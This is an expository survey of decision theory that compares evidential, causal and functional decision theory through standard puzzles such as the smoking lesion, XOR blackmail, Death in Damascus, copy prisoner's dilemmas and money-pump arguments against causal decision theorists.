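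Suppose she expects to take the 1 dollar unless a ray strikes. She then expects to take the 100 dollars only if a ray has struck, so that action has an expected utility of 100 − 1,000 = −900. Taking the 1 dollar has an expected utility of 1, so she takes it, as she expected. If she had instead expected to take the 100 dollars, the expected utilities would have been 100 for taking the 100 dollars and 1 − 1,000 = −999 for taking the 1 dollar, so she would have taken the 100 dollars. In both cases she does what she expected, but in the first she ends up with 99 dollars less.

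If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the two bills come out equal when she gives a probability of about nine in a million to taking the 100 dollars without a ray, and any higher probability is enough for her to choose well. A defender of EDT can reasonably say that hardly anyone is so sure of making a silly choice. However, the threshold depends on how likely and how harmful the accident is, and EDT itself doesn't require the agent to have enough doubt.

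Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the underlying problem is what the conditional distribution contains, rather than division by zero. It contains information about what could lead the agent to take the action, which may have no bearing on what the action would achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with the example of someone who picks up a 1-dollar bill and leaves a 100-dollar bill behind. An onlooker may sensibly infer that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby is buying 1-dollar bills for 1,000 dollars each. But she can't make such a buyer appear by picking up the 1-dollar bill.

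### Whether a deliberating agent can predict her own choice

These examples assume that an agent can assign probabilities to her own options while she is choosing between them. Some philosophers deny this. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such probabilities have no role in a decision. On his view, the agent considers only what she thinks each act would lead to and how much she would like it, then takes the act she likes best, however probable it was. He also argued that bets can't measure these probabilities, because an agent's willingness to bet on her own act depends on what she stands to gain, not on how probable she thinks the act is.

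Levi develops the betting argument. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 dollars if she orders red. She can win the 10 dollars by ordering the wine she already prefers, so the ticket is worth buying at any lower price. If the price she would pay measures her belief, she must be certain that she will order red. But Levi also holds that an agent can deliberate only among acts that she regards as serious possibilities. Ordering white is therefore no longer an option for her, so the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have probabilities for her options. He accepts that she could have them without contradicting herself, but thinks they would be useless in deliberation.

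Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that an agent with any doubt that she will go through with the act may be unwilling to pay the full price. Levi answered that in his example "buy the ticket and order red" is a single option under her control, so the doubt does not arise. Hájek instead rejects the use of bets to measure belief. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. A bet on one's own choice can likewise change the confidence it is supposed to measure.

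Hájek also thinks that a deliberating agent has plenty of evidence about what she will do, such as her past choices and a slight inclination that only she can feel. He follows Joyce's 2002 argument that the agent's own will gives her better evidence about her choice than any onlooker has. She also doesn't have to be certain that she will choose rationally, and even if she is, she may need time to work out which option is rational.

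The ban on such probabilities would also rule out probabilities for other facts. Hájek imagines deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he had a probability for her worrying, he would have the same probability for going to Iraq, so the ban would cover her worrying too. In Newcomb's problem, a probability that the box is full would likewise fix the agent's probability for taking one box.

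Hájek's argument is stronger, since people seem able to judge that they are more likely to order wine than petrol. But EDT has a problem whichever side is right. If Spohn and Levi are right, the ratio that defines an option's expected utility has no denominator, and EDT must rely on basic conditional probabilities from some other source. If Hájek is right, the denominator exists but may be as lopsided as in the cosmic-ray example.

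### The smoking lesion

EDT also gives doubtful advice to agents who are quite unsure what they will do. The traditional example, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives them fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000.

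Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The probability of cancer is then 0.99 given that the agent smokes and 0.01 given that she doesn't. The expected utilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem: 11,000 for smoking and 990,000 for refraining. Under EDT, she should therefore not smoke, although refraining cannot remove a lesion or prevent a cancer. Far fewer people find EDT's answer attractive here than in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis called this kind of reasoning "an irrational policy of managing the news".

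Ellery Eells replied in the 1980s with what philosophers call the tickle defence. The lesion can only affect what the agent does by giving her a desire to smoke, and she can feel that desire, the "tickle", before she decides. Once she knows she has the desire, deciding to smoke gives her no further evidence about the lesion. In the example, an agent who feels the desire knows she has the lesion, so her probability of cancer is 0.99 whatever she does. Smoking still has an expected utility of 11,000, but refraining now has only 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Under EDT she should therefore smoke, even though the formula contains no causal assumptions.

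The defence works only if the agent knows her own motives well enough. Eells thought it unrealistic to suppose she doesn't, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They add that the example is unfair to EDT. In a population of EDT agents who all refrain, smoking and the lesion would not be correlated, so the agent's statistics must come from people who decide differently from her. They call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

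Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem and concluded that an EDT agent would take both boxes. People who favour EDT because it tells them to take one box therefore can't fully welcome this defence. Lewis and Skyrms argued that such attempts to reconcile EDT with CDT fail. Simon Huttegger has since proposed a theory of deliberation meant to reconcile the two, but Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, finds that the tickle approach needs further work before it can do so fully.

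### Evidential blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed a problem in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A software agent that trades on the stock market has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who is known to be honest has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a message. She also finds out whether there is a scandal.

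The researcher sends the message only when either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this procedure and asks for 100 million dollars, but does not reveal whether there is a scandal.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent disposed to pay | Message arrives, agent pays and loses 100 million | No message, agent loses 150 million |
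| Agent disposed to refuse | No message, agent loses nothing | Message arrives, agent refuses and loses 150 million |

An agent disposed to pay loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars on average. An agent disposed to refuse loses 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million. The scandal is equally likely for both agents, so paying does not prevent it.

Now suppose the message has arrived. If the agent pays, the message can be true only if there is no scandal, so the expected loss given payment is 100 million. If it refuses, the message can be true only if there is a scandal, so the expected loss given refusal is 150 million. Under EDT, the agent therefore pays. The original 0.4% no longer affects the calculation, so the agent would pay even if a scandal were a thousand times less likely.

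The source of the correlation is easier to see with many agents. Suppose 1,000 are disposed to pay and 1,000 to refuse, with four scandals in each group. The researcher writes to the 996 payers without a scandal and the four refusers with one. Among the agents that get a message, every payer is free of scandal and every refuser has one, but in the full group of 2,000, paying and scandal are unrelated. The researcher created the correlation by choosing whom to write to.

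In the smoking lesion, a desire linked the act to the bad outcome, and the agent could take that desire into account before acting. The trading agent's correlation remains even if the agent knows all its desires and its own source code. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, prefer this type of problem to the smoking lesion for that reason. In their version, a house may have termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage, and the sender of a message demands $1,000. The problem is usually called XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Yudkowsky, in the short note *termite dilemma*, objects that this is not what people normally mean by blackmail, because the sender did not put the termites there and does not threaten to do anything.

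Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent would refuse to pay only if its probability of paying were pushed down to zero, so that it no longer considered the option. The gap in the formula would then help the agent. But somebody would first have to work out that refusing is better and convince the agent that it will refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Joyce with the objection that a theory that needs this kind of help cannot be called the correct account of rational choice.

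### What a defender of EDT can say

A defender can argue from the agent's evidence. Once the message has arrived, the agent knows that it is not one of the agents that heard nothing. Of the agents that got a message, those that paid lost 100 million each and those that refused lost 150 million each. The defender can say that it would be odd to ignore this record in favour of an average that includes agents that got no message.

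This reply is consistent with the theory, but it weakens an argument for EDT used by the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that one should compare only people who faced the same box contents. In the blackmail problem, defenders of EDT have to restrict the comparison themselves, because across all agents, those that refuse are 99.6 million dollars better off on average.

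A defender could also blame the timing of the calculation. If the agent could commit before any message arrived, conditional probability would give expected losses of 100.2 million for committing to pay and 0.6 million for committing to refuse, so EDT would favour refusing. The problem arises when the agent first updates on the message and then evaluates the single act of paying.

Isaacs and Levinstein give a problem with no predictor, which answers another possible reply, that perfect predictors are too strange to test a theory with. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay 1 dollar to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he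 makes the same choice every time he sees red. One version avoids disputes about how to reason after memory loss by making the light dim in one round and bright in the other, in random order.

John sees a dim red light. The probability that he will be tortured is 0.9 given that he doesn't pay and about 0.867 given that he pays. The second probability is lower because the light may be red as a result of his paying in an earlier round. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture, although paying doesn't affect the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a migraine sufferer who pays a company to add false alarms to its warnings, which makes each warning less alarming but doesn't change the number of migraines.

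Ahmed defends EDT against the general charge that it recommends hiding from bad news. He thinks a theory deserves that charge if it recommends altering one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that anything is fine. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this but still think John's payment is foolish. People who pay are tortured as often as people who don't, so here the argument from results counts against EDT. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because the evidence comes from John's actual choice and not from any feeling that precedes it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the verdict would plausibly change under a ratification requirement, which says that an act must still look best once the agent supposes she has decided on it. They doubt the requirement because in some problems it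 rules out every option.

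## Reading "if I act" as a causal intervention

Under causal decision theory, John should keep his dollar. Paying can change the colour of a later light but not how the coin landed, so it only makes him 1 dollar poorer. Causal decision theorists agree that an agent should weigh what her act would cause and ignore what it merely indicates. They have formalised this idea in several ways, with different assumptions.

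### Counterfactuals and dependency hypotheses

Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (reprinted in 1981), start from the questions people ask when they weigh a major decision. For each act, the agent considers sentences of the form "if I were to do a, then o would happen", which philosophers call counterfactuals and write a □→ o. The expected utility of the act is

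U(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) · U(o)

This replaces the placeholder arrow with an English conditional, and the weights are the agent's probabilities that the conditionals are true. As with the untossed coin, these weights may not add up to 1, and Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows how that can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a bet on a coin toss costs 100 dollars and pays 1 dollar on heads. If neither "I would lose 99 dollars" nor "I would lose 100 dollars" is true, the bet has an expected utility of 0, the same as declining it, so the formula permits the agent to take it.

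Lewis and Skyrms avoid this with a different sum:

U(a) = Σ P(K) · V(a, K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. V(a, K) is the value of doing a if K is true. A dependency hypothesis can include chances. The coin example needs only one hypothesis, under which taking the bet gives an even chance of losing 99 or 100 dollars. The bet is then worth −99.5, so she should decline. The formula is causal because the weights P(K) are the same for every act.

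Lewis built his hypotheses from counterfactuals about chances. Skyrms thought such conditionals too ambiguous, so he used the factors that affect the outcome of the agent's act but that she cannot influence. Gallow proves that the two calculations agree under certain conditions, including that the agent matches her probabilities to the chances she knows about and has no evidence about the future that bypasses those chances. If every chance is 0 or 1, both also agree with Gibbard and Harper's formula. Sobel and Joyce use a more general method for cases where even the chances are indeterminate.

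Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this too conciliatory, and Brad Armendt also thinks the differences are philosophically significant. In 2023 Brian Hedden argued that a theory based on counterfactuals is a superior rival to causal decision theory. Gallow replies that the counterfactual theory is the most popular version of causal decision theory.

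An English conditional can also give an agent the wrong information. In an example from *An argument against some causal decision theories*, an agent wants to go for a walk only if it isn't raining, and it is raining heavily. On one natural reading, "if she went for a walk, it would be dry" is true, because she only walks in dry weather. If she used that reading in the formula, she would go out into the rain. Philosophers call this a backtracking reading, because it involves reasoning from the act back to what must have led to it. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that ordinary English rules out such readings, but allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate a conditional that does. The definition then depends on that stipulation, which already relies on a distinction between what an act affects and what it doesn't.

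### Causal graphs and the do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that makes this distinction explicit. A causal graph has a variable for each relevant fact and arrows from causes to their direct effects. Each variable also has a rule for how it depends on the variables that point to it. To calculate what would happen if the agent took action a, written do(ACT = a), we change the graph as follows:

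1. Delete every arrow that points into the action variable.
2. Set the action variable to a.
3. Follow the arrows out of it and recalculate every variable they lead to.
4. Leave every other variable with the probability it already had.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the rule for choosing an action is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The letter G stands for the graph, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for EDT.

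In the version of the exam where studying has no effect, diligent students pass with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.3. Half the students are diligent, and they are the ones who study. The graph has arrows from temperament to studying and to passing, but none from studying to passing. For do(study), we delete the arrow from temperament to studying, which leaves the probability of a pass at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Studying has an expected utility of 0.55 × 10 − 2 = 3.5, against 5.5 for not studying.

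If studying itself raises the chance of a pass from 0.3 to 0.8, the graph has an arrow from studying to passing. The expected utilities are then 6 for studying and 3 for not studying. The college's records fit both graphs, so someone has to supply the right one, perhaps after an experiment that randomly assigns students to study or not. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Pearl's work on how to infer a graph from observation and experiment.

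A student who is unsure which graph is right can treat each as one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. If she gives them equal probability, studying is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 4.75 and not studying is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 4.25, so she should study. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that causal models offer new tools for causal decision theory. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* finds three problems with their proposal and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly Lewis and Skyrms's theory.

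With a graph, the difficulties of conditional probability largely disappear. The operator never divides by the probability of the action, so an agent who is certain to take the 1-dollar bill can still evaluate taking the 100 dollars. In the cosmic-ray example, the probability of a ray stays at one in a million whichever bill the agent considers taking. The expected hospital cost is therefore a tenth of a cent, and she takes the 100 dollars. The trading agent that receives the blackmail message refuses to pay, because no arrow runs from paying to the scandal and paying would cost another 100 million dollars.

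The formula also needs a single variable for the action. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT underspecified for this reason. An accurate description of a machine contains transistors, and nothing in it marks out one item as "the action". They expect this to be especially hard if an agent runs on several machines. Suppose three computers run the same program, and a valve opens if at least two of them output "open". If the action variable is the output of one computer, changing it while the other two stay the same never changes what the valve does. If the action variable is the result of the vote, changing it always does. Both graphs can be correct about the causes. (The agent that might overheat raises a related problem, since a single variable leaves out the computation behind the action.)

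### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Soares and Fallenstein apply the operator to a game between two identical deterministic programs. Both programs have the information that they are identical, and each must cooperate or defect without communicating. The table gives one program's utility.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Neither program's action causes the other's, so setting one program's action doesn't change its copy's. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p, and defecting is worth 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

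Gibbard, Harper, Lewis and Joyce all accept defection in such cases. They argue that the choice has no effect on the copy, and that defecting gains 1 whatever the copy does. Programs that cooperate with their copies do end up richer, but that is because their opponents cooperate, which their own choices did not cause. Schwarz takes the same view of Newcomb's problem.

Critics reply that two of the four cells can't occur. Identical programs with the same input give the same output, so the only possible results are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The causal calculation uses the same p for both actions, but p is 1 if the program cooperates and 0 if it defects.

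A causal theorist can answer that hypotheticals are meant to describe things that don't happen. But the programs' code rules out a mismatch between them. The easiest way to imagine one is a hardware fault in one machine, and a program working out what to output isn't choosing whether to have a fault. The dominance argument, that defecting is better in every column, can't settle the matter because it assumes that the column stays the same when the row changes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every reading of the arrow has its own version of dominance, so dominance is not an independent argument for CDT.

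The copy doesn't have to be exact. If the opponent takes the same action 90% of the time, cooperating brings 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and defecting brings 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperators do better on average whenever the actions match more than 75% of the time. In the causal calculation, defecting is still better by 1.

### Death in Damascus

CDT at least gives a stable answer in these games, but it does not in a problem popularised by Gibbard and Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death's appointment book already said Aleppo.

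In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent knows that Death predicts perfectly where she will be. Survival adds 1,000,000 to her payoff, and fleeing subtracts 1,000.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Flee | 999,000 | −1,000 |

Let q be the agent's probability that Death will be in Damascus. Since Death predicts perfectly, q is also her probability that she will stay. But she holds q fixed when she evaluates an action, so staying is worth 1,000,000 × (1 − q) and fleeing is worth 1,000,000 × q − 1,000.

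| Her probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 899,000 |
| 0.1 | 900,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.5005 | 499,500 | 499,500 |

If she expects to stay, fleeing looks much better. But once she notices that this makes her likely to flee, staying looks better. She could keep going back and forth until Death arrives, or stop at an arbitrary point and act against her own forecast.

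One response is to add the ratification requirement to CDT, so that a choice must still look best once the agent knows she will make it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem. In Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable, so the requirement rules out both.

Skyrms developed a model of deliberation that makes the changes gradual, and Frank Arntzenius and Joyce applied it to problems like this one. The agent starts out unsure what she will do and calculates the value of each option. The result is evidence about what she will do, because she considers herself rational and so more likely to do what looks best. She raises the probability of that option somewhat, revises her beliefs about where Death will be, and calculates again. In this problem, a suitable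 rule for revising the probabilities leads her to 50.05% for staying and 49.95% for fleeing. Both options then have the same value, so she has no reason to revise further.

Soares and Levinstein explain that Joyce then permits her to do either, while Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe. She could also flip a mental coin with the same probabilities, but Death can predict that too. She dies in every case, and nearly half the time she also spends 1,000 on the journey.

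The method works better in a problem by Andy Egan. An agent would like all psychopaths dead and can press a button that kills them, but she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it. At first she thinks she is probably not a psychopath, so pressing looks good. As she becomes more likely to press, she worries more that the button would kill her, and pressing looks worse. Soares and Levinstein think Joyce's method gets this case nearly right, since the agent's strong wish to live keeps the probability of pressing low.

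Ahmed's objection adds a truly random coin to the Damascus problem. The agent can buy the coin for 1 dollar and let it decide where she goes. Death knows whether she will buy it but can't predict how it will land, so buying it gives her a 50% chance of survival. With the figures above, buying the coin is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499,499. Without the coin, she is certain to die and can get at most 0.

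The causal calculation also gives the coin a value of 499,499, whatever q is. But it gives staying and fleeing a value of 499,500 each when her beliefs are in equilibrium, and otherwise gives one of them an even higher value. She therefore refuses the coin to save a dollar. She has the facts right, since she knows that Death will find her. Her mistake is to rely on a hypothetical in which Death's location has nothing to do with hers, which gives her about an even chance of survival that she doesn't believe she has.

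Soares and Levinstein add a case that no method of deliberation can fix. Flight to Aleppo is now free, survival is worth 1,000, and the agent can also climb Mount Olympus for 1,001. If she dies there, she talks with the gods, which she values at 1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

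Olympus is the worst option in every column, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. But Death will be wherever she goes, so climbing Olympus gets her 500 and the other options get her nothing. A causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can defend ruling out Olympus in the same way. Refusing the random coin is harder to defend, because buying it is not worse in every column. If Death is in Damascus, buying it is better than staying there.

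### Determinism and a bet on the past

These problems involve a predictor, but determinism alone can create a similar conflict. Suppose the past and the laws of nature together determine what the agent does. If she had acted differently, either the past would have been different or some event would have violated the laws. The causal reading holds the past fixed, so the hypothetical contains a violation of the laws. Deleting the arrows into the action variable has the same effect, since it removes the influence of the action's actual causes.

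This rarely matters, because people seldom have a stake in the exact state of the distant past. Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) gives an example in which an agent does. She must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | Past causes her to take Bet 2 | Past does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins 10 | loses 1 |
| Bet 2 | wins 1 | loses 10 |

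She can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is better by 9 in both columns, so CDT recommends it. But if she is certain of determinism, she knows that taking Bet 1 would mean the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so she would lose 1. By the same reasoning, she knows she would win 1 with Bet 2.

A causal theorist could keep the laws fixed and let the past vary with the act. Bet 2 would then be the better choice. However, the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem is also part of the past, so the theorist would need another reason to hold the forecast fixed. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2021), Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson look for a compromise that still bases deliberation on counterfactuals but distinguishes those relevant to a decision from the rest. This gives the answer they want in deterministic cases, but it adds a test of relevance to the definition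 of the arrow.

### Taking money from causal decision theorists

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe how a seller can use an imperfect prediction to profit from a causal decision theorist. The seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

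Whichever box he buys contains the 3 dollars with probability 0.25, so he loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 dollars on average, while he would lose nothing by walking away. But on the causal reading, the chance that a box is full does not depend on whether he buys it. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box appears to gain him at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars on average, so he buys a box.

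A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers. This is a Dutch book, a series of offers that guarantees a loss. An earlier note, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, sketches a similar argument for agents whose causal expectations differ from their conditional ones, though its author has since replaced it with a better version.

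This is stronger evidence against CDT than Newcomb's problem because the causal theorist starts with his money and hands it over, whereas in Newcomb's problem he can say that the predictor had already denied him the million.

The seller needs very little accuracy in predicting the buyer, since she can adjust the amount in the boxes. If she is right 55% of the time, she can use 2.10 dollars instead of 3. A box he buys then holds 0.45 × 2.10 = 0.945 dollars on average, but at least one box appears to him to hold 0.5 × 2.10 = 1.05. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

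Tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would help the buyer in the original game. But ordinary CDT never requires him to toss it, because it never ranks the toss above the better of the two boxes. The seller could also empty the boxes if she sees a coin toss. Tossing would then have a bad causal effect, so a causal decision theorist would choose a box without tossing.

Some causal theorists might say that decision theory isn't meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show what is distinctive about CDT. Another defence is to accept the Monday payment as a conflict between what the buyer wants at different times, since CDT already involves such conflicts. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to take one box before the predictor examines the agent, and taking both boxes afterwards. But that agent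 loses her influence over the prediction once she has been examined, whereas the buyer loses no influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. This defence also doesn't apply to the original offer, which involves a single decision.

Ratification doesn't help either, because none of the three options is ratifiable. If the buyer knew he would buy box 1, box 2 would look better, and vice versa. If he knew he would buy neither, both boxes would probably be full, so he would want to buy one.

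A more promising change is to give up precise probabilities. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is probably empty. If he judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, he declines both boxes. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by 1,000 on every distribution. This keeps the causal reading of the arrow, but the buyer no longer maximises a single expected utility.

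The remaining option is to abandon two-boxing. Under EDT, the buyer expects a box to be worth 75 cents if he buys it, so he keeps his dollar. But under EDT he pays in the blackmail problem.

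## Reading "if I act" as a change in what a decision procedure outputs

If functional decision theory (FDT) works as intended, an agent who follows it keeps her dollar when the seller offers the two boxes, and refuses the blackmailer. When she considers a different choice, a prediction of her choice changes with it, as under EDT, but a scandal or a lesion stays the same, as under CDT. FDT therefore needs a principled way to distinguish a prediction from a lesion.

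### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, we can be almost certain that the other does too, even if they have different designs and no connection. The calculators may have a common cause in the history of arithmetic on Earth, but their displays would also match if one belonged to aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function, in Yudkowsky and Soares's terms.

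On this account, causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who writes down what a calculator displays would have written something else if it had displayed something else. Things that match only by coincidence don't depend on each other. If the Paris calculator is pink and one in Tokyo happens to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

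An agent's decision procedure is also a function, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. A predictor who models her well is like the second calculator, so the forecast depends on what the function returns, whereas a lesion doesn't model anything. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a causal decision theorist treats the two cases differently if she can bind herself in advance. Before the forecast, she would commit to taking one box. She wouldn't commit to giving up smoking, because giving it up has no effect on her risk of cancer.

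### From an undefined operator to an unknown graph

The first formula for the theory is

FDT*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

The operator true(φ) takes a logical sentence φ and changes the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario in which φ is true. With such an operator, one could ask how probable one unproved mathematical conjecture would be if another were false. Here φ is the sentence "my procedure, given P and x, returns a". The procedure refers to its own output, but this is harmless, because a program can contain a description of itself without already containing its answer. However, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that "it's not clear how to define" the operator.

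Their second formula uses Pearl's do-operator instead:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The graph G now represents logical and mathematical dependence as well as causal dependence. The agent applies the operator to the variable for her procedure's output instead of the variable for her action. Her observations x are only an input to the procedure, so she does not condition on them, although she would under CDT.

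In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the output to both her action and the forecast. She may be nearly certain she will take one box, and so think the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. Setting the output to "both boxes" lowers that probability to 0.01, so taking both still looks worse. In the smoking problem, no arrow leads from the output to the lesion, so smoking is better by 1,000.

Given G, the calculation is routine. Pearl has methods for inferring a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they don't know whether Pearl's framework can represent such dependence satisfactorily.

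### Drawing the graph

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows the obstacles most clearly, in discussing a version of UDT that needs the same kind of graph. Whoever draws the graph has to find every place where the agent's procedure runs. An opponent may run the same procedure in another programming language, or in deliberately obscure code. It may be easy to prove that two particular programs agree, but no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always return the same output. Such a program could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

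In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign means what it means here, but the same sums as ours if people in that country use it to mark positive numbers. The physical process is identical in both cases. A looser rule for deciding which physical processes run a given computation could find the agent's procedure in too many places, perhaps even in some part of the American economy. Supposing that the procedure had a different output would then mean supposing a different economy too.

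Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied below the post that other questions also need such facts. For example, if suffering depends on what a brain computes, there must be some fact about what the brain computes. He agreed that the economy example is one of the main obstacles and that a successful account must avoid this consequence.

A graph also has to represent partial copies. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that does what she does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right graph has an arrow to the opponent's action from her procedure, and another from a random variable that determines whether the opponent copies or reverses her choice. With the same payoffs as in the game between identical programs, cooperating is then worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so she cooperates. Without the arrow from her procedure, the opponent's action stays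 fixed when her procedure's output changes, and defecting is better by 1. A different opponent might match her 80% of the time only because the two had a similar upbringing. The statistics would be the same, so we can't tell from them whether the arrow belongs in the graph.

MacAskill thinks most predictors would resemble this second opponent. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, someone could predict the agent's choice from her nationality. Such a predictor doesn't run or represent her procedure, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes. But the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Demski answers that taking both may be correct when the prediction is this crude. He also suggests that there could be a weak link between the agent's choice and those of other Scots. Suppose a Scottish agent takes both boxes partly because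 of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. When she supposes that she takes one box, perhaps she should suppose that those 10% do too, although this may not be enough to change the forecast.

Many cases lie between a gene and a full simulation, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change at some point between them should reverse the advice. Demski replies that every theory that maximises expected utility has such jumps, since a tiny change in value can make a different option the best. This fairly defends sudden changes in advice, but it doesn't help us decide where the arrow should first appear. Soares and Fallenstein leave the same question open for programs that reason about the agent with an imperfect model. To know whether a rough model of the agent would return a different answer if she did, we need an account of how changing one logical fact affects another.

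### Supposing that a function returns what it does not return

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) puts the underlying problem in symbols. Let f be the agent's decision procedure and x her situation, and suppose that f(x) = b. To compare her options, she has to ask what would happen if f(x) = c. This is a logical counterfactual, like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, because a deterministic function can't return a different output for the same input.

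In the best-known theory of counterfactuals, which Stalnaker and Lewis developed, "if A were true, C would be true" holds if C is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is true in no possible world, the conditional is trivially true whatever C is. Suppose the agent's procedure returns "both boxes" in no possible world. Then "if my procedure returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be empty" and "if my procedure returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be full" are both true, so the agent can't use them to calculate an expected utility.

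Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* reaches the same result from how mathematicians reason. Mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime accept whatever follows, including a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent supposes things in this way, it follows that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million and that it holds a round square.

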